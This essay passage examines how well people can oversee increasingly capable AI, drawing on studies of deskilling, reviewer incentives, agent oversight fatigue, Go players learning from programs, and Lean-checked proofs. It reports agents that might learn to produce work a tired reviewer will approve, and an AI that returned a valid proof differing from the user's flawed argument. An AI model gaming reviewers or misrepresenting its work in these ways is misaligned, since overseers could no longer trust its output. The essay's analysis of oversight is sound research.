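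A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before the AI period, 26.7 per cent during it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, but the remaining gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The AI helped the beginners while it was on but had no lasting effect on their skill.

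Both studies are consistent with a modest loss of skill, although their results look different. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after the introduction of AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. For experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the figure was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they had never relied on it much. Some loss of expert skill within months is plausible, but neither study shows conclusively whether it happens.

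Evidence that AI can stop learners from gaining a skill is stronger, because it includes randomised trials. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who used a standard chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints designed by teachers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm.

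Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar problem among adults. They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs.

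Learners who stop evaluating an AI's output may find it hard to start again. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a qualitative study of software engineering students, describes participants who got stuck and responded by handing even more of the work to the AI. One had begun using it for parts of a project that were new to them, and then could not tell whether its many changes were on the right track.

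### Why vigilance becomes expensive

An organisation might try to keep reviewers attentive by paying them for good work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The cost rises because, when errors are rare, a reviewer who does nothing will still nearly always submit correct work.

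Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a model that makes the effect easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that the AI gets an item wrong. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which in this example is also her chance of catching an error. Suppose the effort costs her the equivalent of e²/2 dollars per item, so that half effort costs 12.5 cents. Her employer cannot see how hard she works and pays her B dollars for every item that turns out to be correct. Her expected gain per item is

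B × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate Bp and costs her at the rate e, so she increases her effort until e = Bp. To get half effort from her, the employer must set B at 0.5/p. The table also assumes that each error she misses costs the employer $1,000.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct item | Average pay per item | Average loss her effort prevents, per item |
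|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $50.00 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $5.00 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $0.50 |

The employer gains from paying for review when the error rate is 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, the pay is about ten times what the review saves. Even at 0.1 per cent, the reviewer's effort would be worthwhile in itself, because it costs the reviewer 12.5 cents and prevents an average loss of 50 cents. But paying for correct items is far too expensive a way to obtain that effort.

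Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule that depends only on the accuracy of the submitted work, the cost of sustaining effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. The result covers spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers, although the cost may grow more slowly under some rules than in the table.

The proof assumes that pay cannot fall below zero. If the employer could fine reviewers, a $500 fine for each missed error would lead them to make half effort at the 0.1 per cent error rate, and the fines would average only 25 cents per item. But the reviewer would risk $500 on a job that pays very little per item. The model also leaves out professional pride and concern for the people an error might hurt, which probably keep many reviewers working harder than their pay alone would justify.

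Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, says managers in this position may rationally limit their use of AI, let it run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The magazine recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. This would help only if the serious errors occurred where people expected them.

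### Legal duties and blame

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act nevertheless requires human oversight of high-risk systems by people who can understand a system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

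Awareness of automation bias may not protect an overseer much. The paid participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment learned after every puzzle whether their answer was right. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they still followed it more than half the time.

An overseer who misses an error may also take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The overseer protects the technological system instead, because responsibility falls on a human who had little control over it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left unprepared pilots in control. Article 14 could reduce this problem if companies give overseers real power to intervene, but could make it worse if companies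 only add a person who signs off.

### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents, which carry out many steps without direction at each one, make the reviewer's job harder still. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to judge whether each of its actions is safe while trying to get her own work done. The agent produces plans, tool commands and explanations faster than she can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. She tires of approving requests and pays less attention to them. Her skills also fade because the agent does the work that would have maintained them.

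Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers may treat a reviewer's approvals as evidence of success and train the AI agent on them, which could teach it to produce work that a tired person will accept. Their position paper combines research on older automation with recent findings about generative AI, including users' reports that they lose concentration. Each step of their argument has some support, but the paper does not show experimentally that overseeing an agent reduces a person's ability to oversee it.

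They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as users adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a plan that the user has to follow as it unfolds. Adaptation may also not be enough because a very reliable system gives people few failures to learn from.

Better explanations and activity logs are not enough to stop reviewers from missing machine errors. Mitchell and colleagues agree that both are necessary, but people rarely read explanations closely, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can increase trust in it. Explanations and logs also don't shorten a reviewer's long hours or supply missing expertise.

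### Which remedies work?

Mitchell and colleagues collect many remedies from earlier research and add a few of their own, but they do not test them. The evidence for four of the main remedies varies considerably.

Some experimental evidence supports asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people who were choosing ingredients to replace in meals. Some designs made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. With these designs as a group, people accepted wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown a recommendation and an explanation, but they still accepted some. People liked these designs less, which may discourage companies from using them.

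An independent judgement can help a reviewer catch a machine's error. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that an automated warning of American missile launches was false and reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. That warning system was much simpler than modern AI, and Petrov had some idea of what a real attack should look like. A reviewer checking an AI's rainfall forecast for a deliberately cooled planet can still write down her own estimate before seeing the forecast, but her estimate may not be good enough to expose an error in the AI's.

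In theory, an organisation can solve the payment problem with seeded errors, which are mistakes it plants in the AI's output to see whether reviewers catch them. In the earlier example, an employer could plant errors in 5 per cent of items and pay $10 for each one the reviewer caught. The reviewer would then make half effort for an average bonus of 25 cents per item, however rarely the AI made errors of its own. Yin and colleagues prove the general result for reviewers who respond rationally to incentives. The method works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from natural ones.

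Experiments also suggest that exposure to frequent targets can help people notice rare ones. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that several attempts to reduce misses failed. But short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback made people more willing to report a target, even after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. This willingness tends to increase false alarms. Seeding may therefore be the most promising remedy for lapses of attention, although evidence from image searches may not apply to long documents or the plans of AI agents.

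Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Organisations can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that they plant errors and revealing each one afterwards. But organisations can only plant errors where they already know the right answer. For the cooling programme, engineers could plant a mistake in a calculation, but not a mistake about the climate that no scientist has yet recognised.

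The case for limiting workload is less direct. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited supports breaks and rotation. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, among people who used the AI regularly, accuracy on puzzles where it was wrong fell from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent under a 30-second limit. But even those with unlimited time got about four out of five of these puzzles wrong. Giving reviewers more time probably helps, but many will not use it to check.

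Regular practice without the system is an old and sensible response to skill loss. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. The colonoscopy studies did not test this kind of practice, so they do not show how much a doctor would need to stay good at catching the AI's mistakes.

The amount could be large. *The Institutional Window* (2026) examines a model by Singh and colleagues in which people learn only from cases where the AI fails, while their skill decays steadily. The share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill constant is

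h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate at which people learn from failures and γ is the rate at which their skill decays. If learning and decay have equal rates, people must handle 91 per cent of cases when the AI fails 10 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent when it fails 1 per cent of the time. Few organisations would keep a system that required this. However, the result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If actively checking a correct answer taught them as much as a failure does, the required share would be 50 per cent at either failure rate.

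Practice also has to resemble the emergency that people are preparing for. A simulator lets people rehearse rare faults they have never met, but only faults its designers know about. For unknown faults, Bainbridge advised teaching operators general strategies and giving them practice at solving problems with the information they have.

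## Can people learn new judgement from superhuman machines?

Practice can preserve skills people already have, but a partnership could offer more in unfamiliar situations if people also gained new judgement from a machine that outperforms them. The best evidence that they can comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by four games to one. Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five. Afterwards, Lee wondered whether the moves he had always known were the right ones.

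The first superhuman Go program became publicly available in February 2017. Professionals began studying with such programs but could not use them during matches, so their match play shows what they could do unaided.

### Better moves after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They marked the moves with KataGo, a superhuman program that estimates a player's chance of winning after any move. The quality of a human move is

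Quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the human's gives 52 per cent, the human's move scores 97.

The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move that made each game differ from every earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves had been played in the same order before but the first ten had not, the tenth was the novel move. The novelty score is 60 minus the number of that move, which is 50 in this example, so games that depart earlier score higher.

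The quality of Go players' moves changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from earlier games sooner. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which left novel moves only about 0.10 points worse.

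Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement when they measured moves with another program, Leela Zero. They analysed 749,190 moves, the first 30 from each of 24,973 professional games between 2015 and 2019. Before February 2017, a professional's move gave a chance of winning on average 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move. That gap then shrank by 0.76 points, about 30 per cent. Over a player's first 15 moves, this adds up to roughly 11 points, though an opponent who has improved equally will cancel it.

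These results count against TuesdayBornWhale's doubt that experts have gained much from the programs. But most of the gap between human and machine play remained, and even the best professionals have no realistic chance of beating the programs. Players had learned to play better but still could not reliably judge the programs' moves.

Both studies used a program to mark the moves, so people scored higher for playing like a program. Winning is a more independent test. Choi and colleagues found that players who were under 27 when the first superhuman program came out improved more than older players. These younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older ones before 2017 and 58.5 per cent afterwards. Adjusting for other factors reduced the increase to 2.4 percentage points. Some of that increase might have happened without the program, because the same young players were gaining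 experience while their older opponents aged.

The improvement probably did not come from practising more against a computer, because people seem to gain most from a machine that is better than they are. Choi and colleagues found no improvement in move quality after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program weaker than professionals. They also describe research by Gaessler and Piezunka, which found that early chess computers helped only players weaker than the computers.

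### Insight or memory?

Players may have gained insight into the game or simply memorised the programs' moves. The difference matters for unprecedented decisions because memorised moves do not help in a situation nobody has studied.

Shin and colleagues tested the memory explanation in several ways. They removed the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, by which point about 99 per cent of games no longer matched any earlier one. It also rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's best line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

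The increase in novelty also remained when the researchers counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It remained again when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if these had been played before AlphaGo. If people had only been copying such games, their moves should no longer have looked new.

Memorisation could explain some of the improvement in all of these tests. Go programs display several good moves at once, so a player could have memorised one that was not KataGo's first choice. A board that is new as a whole can contain a corner that both players have memorised. Players can look up replies to an opponent's likely departures. Professionals everywhere also gained access to the programs at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Shin and colleagues reasonably conclude that memorisation cannot be the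 only explanation, but their design cannot show how much of the improvement came from insight.

Players clearly memorised some of what they learned. In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues studied standard corner patterns, defined as the first eight moves in a corner, in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The pattern that became most common after 2017 had hardly ever appeared before, but soon made up 18.7 per cent of all corner patterns. The share of the four most common patterns rose from 8–13 per cent to as much as 37 per cent. Players also spent less time on these patterns during games and more on later, less predictable positions, as we would expect if they had prepared the patterns at home.

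Novelty rose even as variety in the corners fell, which is possible because players can combine a small stock of corner patterns into whole-board positions that nobody has seen before.

The improvement was largest in the opening. Over the first 30 moves, younger players improved by 0.203 points per move more than older players did, compared with 0.050 over the first 180 moves. Choi and colleagues suggest that programs help most in the opening because people find the possibilities hardest to evaluate there. However, the opening is also the easiest part to memorise, so memorisation could explain the pattern too.

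The drawback of this convergence for a partnership is that people who learn from the same program may come to share its errors, and superhuman Go programs do have weaknesses. People's judgement becomes more accurate, but the opportunity Ω, the share of cases that only people get right, may shrink.

### How professionals studied with the programs

In interviews quoted by Choi and colleagues, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player in 2020, said he looked at an AI program's suggested moves, explored other positions and used the program to predict how opponents would open. Professionals used to replay their games together and argue about where someone had gone wrong. Shin said the programs made this discussion almost meaningless, because players could now find the mistake from a sudden drop in the winning chance.

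The researchers had no records of how much each player used the programs, so they looked for indirect signs of use. After 2017, players more often chose the program's top suggestion, and this change was larger among younger players. Moves also improved more in China and South Korea than in Japan, where people had shown much less interest in AlphaGo. Players made 34 per cent fewer serious mistakes, defined as moves that cut their chance of winning by ten percentage points or more.

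The strongest players changed their openings the most. By 2021, the ten most common corner patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those top players used, compared with 52.6 per cent for the lowest-ranked professionals. Choi and colleagues suggest that strong players are better at working out why a move is good, which the programs do not explain. But weaker professionals improved the quality of their moves slightly more, by up to 49 per cent compared with 45 per cent for top players, so copying a good move can evidently help a player who does not fully understand it.

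### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract the ideas behind its moves as well as the moves themselves. Earlier work gave some reason to think that people could understand those ideas. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues identified many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game.

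AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, its internal representation. In one of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied, this list has 16,384 numbers. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this representation, which they described by a list of weights, v. Multiplying each number in a position's representation, z, by the matching weight and adding up the results gives a measure of how strongly the concept is present, written v·z.

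To find such directions, the researchers chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The better version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. That is enough to expect about 61 per cent of the points in a match against the other, so it had probably learned something that the weaker one had not. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had selected with worse lines that the search had explored. They then looked for the smallest set of weights for which, at every step of the compared lines,

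v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

Here z⁺ comes from the selected line and z⁻ from a worse one. For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality. "Smallest" means that the sizes of the weights add up to as little as possible, which tends to leave most of them at zero. (The solution must also exclude the useless case in which every weight is zero.)

For example, suppose the representation had only three numbers: 2, 5 and 1 for the selected line, and 2, 3 and 1 for the worse one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 5 and 3, so they pick out the one number that differs. In a real network, such a direction might represent a useful idea or only a quirk of one position.

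The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The student learned the concept faster from the positions that illustrated it. This stage of selection removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

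Next, they tested whether the remaining concepts were absent from human games. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced its weights more accurately than the human directions did, regardless of how many they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent. A concept that passes this test fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a grandmaster may still have thought of it.

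Finally, they chose positions in which the concept's weights again scored AlphaZero's selected line above a worse one, and turned them into puzzles with AlphaZero's move as the answer. The researchers did not have to describe the concepts in words, which they found hard to do without oversimplifying.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero's plan took two moves to reach the same square. The detour lured an enemy pawn forward, which weakened the shelter around the king. In one continuation, that weakness made it worth giving up the queen, the most valuable piece. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's plans, and two of four new ones afterwards.

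### Results for four grandmasters

An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but does not match them to their scores. Each player first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

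| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2025 version gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which does not match its counts. The earlier version gives that player's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16. All four players improved by either figure, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half.

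Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for changes like these, so the result is less certain than their figure suggests.

The study also had no control group of grandmasters who attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions between them. The second set may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The players may also have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and so looked for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas.

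The test may have missed some learning too. It counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, and players often mentioned that move in their notes before choosing another. Players also had a fixed time to study, and Schut and colleagues think that more time, or the chance to try their own moves against AlphaZero, might have helped. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that the best human experts can learn some of what a superhuman system has learned, but it doesn't show how much, or whether less expert people could learn it.

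### What made games favourable

Go and chess make it unusually easy to learn new judgement from a superhuman program. The goal is fixed, and every game ends with a result that both players accept. The program can evaluate a move within seconds. Practice takes only time, so players can do as much as they like, and they can ask the program about any position, including ones that have never occurred. They also have good reason to trust its answers, because it beats every human player.

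The rules of professional play also help people learn, because players must compete without the program and so have to remember or understand what they learn from it. By contrast, beginners in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial had the AI's help during the procedure and showed no lasting gain in skill. People have less reason to learn when a system supplies the answer whenever they need it, and they may lose skills they already have.

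Other unprecedented decisions meet fewer of these conditions.

| Condition | Go and chess | Mathematical proofs | Cooling the planet | Choosing a society's temperament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Fast, clear feedback | Yes | When someone can check the proof | Only for short-term forecasts | No |
| Unlimited practice | Yes | Mostly | Only in simulations | No |
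| Answers on any case | Yes | Yes, but some are wrong | Yes, but people cannot confirm many | Yes, but people cannot confirm many |

Mathematics comes closest to games, since people can pose as many problems as they like and check many of the answers. But readers may learn little from a correct proof.

In the cooling programme, climatologists could question an AI system about thousands of spraying schedules and practise predicting the rainfall in each simulation. They would probably improve, but they would be learning how the simulation behaves, and if it were wrong about the monsoon, they would learn the same mistake. A Go program can also misjudge positions, but it plays by the exact rules of the game.

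Climatologists could learn more safely from the parts of the problem that give quick results. If an AI system predicts tomorrow's rainfall better than they do, they can study its forecasts, make their own and compare both with the next day's weather. Some of what they learn, such as how storms form over warm seas, might still apply on a deliberately cooled planet. But they could not tell in advance which lessons would apply, because the spraying would change the conditions in which they had learned them.

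A society choosing the temperament of its future members could use a simulation to learn how a calmer population would behave. But the simulation would not show whether its citizens had become better at choosing between calm and ambition.

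## What does a machine-checked proof settle?

People who cannot match a machine's judgement may still be able to check its answers. Suppose a puzzle asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A person working by hand might divide by 2, 3, 5 and each larger prime, and would find 83 on the 23rd attempt. If a machine gives her 83 and 97, she can confirm the answer with a single multiplication, without knowing how the machine found it. The gap in effort between finding an answer and checking it widens as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover such primes from their product in a practical amount of time.

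Other answers have no such quick test. Nobody can confirm that there are infinitely many primes by trying numbers one at a time. A proof reaches the conclusion in a finite number of steps, each small enough to check. The reader only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, without searching for the right steps among a vast number of possible ones as the author did. But mathematicians writing for each other skip the steps they consider obvious, so a reader can spend months filling the gaps in a long proof, or overlook a gap that nobody can fill.

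### How Lean checks a proof

In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks them all mechanically. Lean treats a statement as a description of the evidence that would establish it, and a proof as a piece of evidence that fits the description. For example, take the statement that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. Evidence for "P and Q" is a pair, with the evidence for P first and the evidence for Q second. The proof takes such a pair, h, and swaps its parts:

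theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

The statement comes before ":=", and the proof term comes after it. Here h.2 is the second part of the pair, the evidence for Q. If the author forgot to swap the parts and wrote ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, Lean would reject the proof, because the first place requires evidence for Q and h.1 is evidence for P.

Serious proofs are too long to write this way, so people and AI systems use commands that build the proof term for them. Lean's core, the kernel, then checks the finished term. An AI system may guess wildly while looking for a proof, but a kernel that works correctly will reject any false step, so people can accept a proof from a machine they do not trust.

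People who rely on a Lean proof still have to trust the kernel, the program that checks it, although it is small enough that other programmers have written independent versions to check it against. They also have to accept the axioms, the assumptions that Lean takes without proof. Most Lean mathematics uses the same three, but an author can add others, and a false one could allow anything to be proved. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, called "sorry". A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows any use of the placeholder.

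A human needs to read the statement and its definitions, because Lean cannot check whether they express what the author meant. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of a definition that goes wrong without any warning. It defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But the usual Lean function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If an AI system used this function, it would set n to 0, and Lean would accept theorems about n even though no number fits the intended definition.

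Even when a machine-checked proof is very long, the statement a person needs to check can be short. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician who knows Lean could compare that sentence with the formal version in a few minutes.

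### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, and mathematicians had to decide what machine-checked proofs were worth to them. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. The paper announced a proof that a flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time.

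About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been applying it to closely related problems, with help from AI models. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI learned of their approach, but OpenAI denies using their work.

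The official problem has four versions, labelled A to D, and proving any one of them solves it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI says it proved C and D. These versions allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, so the proof does not settle whether a fluid can break down without one.

Few mathematicians think the result is wrong, because Lean accepted the code. But they had trouble learning anything from the 166-page manuscript. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complains that the manuscript doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement arguing that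 solving problems is only a means to understanding.

OpenAI supplied Lean code for every result in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but not for every result in its next large release. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and only about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

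OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the problems in its own audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. A faithful Lean proof would have exposed the sign error before publication.

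Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in those without Lean proofs. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. The company tried about 4,000 problems, and it is hard to judge how reliable the model is without seeing the failures.

Deciding which manuscripts deserve attention also takes experts' time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI helped set up asked AI laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. Hindustan Times reports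 that OpenAI declined.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction, from three dimensions to any number. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for these two results.

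The third result was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four known fundamental forces, exists as a consistent theory. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. Mathematicians objected that such secrecy made needless errors more likely, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

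On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. The physicists had checked that the statement in the Lean code, which runs to about a million lines, matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. The proof does not address the other half of the problem, the mass gap, which requires showing that the theory predicts no massless particles.

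Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes that OpenAI has solved even half of the problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, accepts a weak form of existence only if the solver also proves further properties of the theory. He argues that OpenAI proved only the weak form. Jaffe sat on the committee that accepted the proof, and Witten has called it a "very important milestone", which counts somewhat against Woit's reading. But Lean cannot resolve this, because the disagreement is about what the problem asks for.

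The committee had published the manuscript by late November. It also covers theories of the particles inside atomic nuclei and what OpenAI calls a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the committee's assessments of those parts highly incomplete. He calls the Standard Model claim fraudulent because the theory lacks a Higgs field.

| Claim | What OpenAI or the committee released | Status by the end of November 2026 |
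|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes flows can break down under a smooth force | Manuscript and Lean code | Most mathematicians who have commented think it is true |
| 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results | Manuscripts, with Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | Three withdrawn and at least 14 revised; many still unreviewed |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | Model's output | Experts had only begun to assess it in early November |
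| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Model's output | Experts had only begun to assess it in early November |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | Manuscript and Lean code | Committee accepts it; critics dispute that it meets the prize definition |
| Theories of nuclear particles and the Standard Model | Manuscript | Committee's assessments incomplete |

The Clay Institute has not recognised the Navier–Stokes proof and cannot yet do so. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

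### When the code and the manuscript differ

A Lean proof of the right theorem does not show that the accompanying manuscript is correct. Bastounis and colleagues first demonstrate this with a school-level theorem: if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, which gives the factorisation as

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square times a factor that is nonnegative when x ≥ −1. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write their argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. A user who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that her own argument was sound.

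They found a similar mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. One step of the proof bounds the solution N⁻¹F of an equation in which F is a known function and N is a type of derivative. The manuscript and the code use different bounds:

Manuscript: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ᵣ is the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, and C and K are constants independent of F. The manuscript uses four extra derivatives of F to control m derivatives of the solution, and the code uses five.

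The extra derivative comes from how each argument adds up an infinite series. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k, and each bounded derivative of F tightens the bound on high-frequency waves by another power of |k|. Solving the equation uses up one power, and taking m derivatives of the solution uses up m more. Starting with m + 4 powers leaves three, which is enough because the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ is finite in two dimensions. The Lean argument keeps four, so it requires one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion, and its bound does not establish the one in the manuscript.

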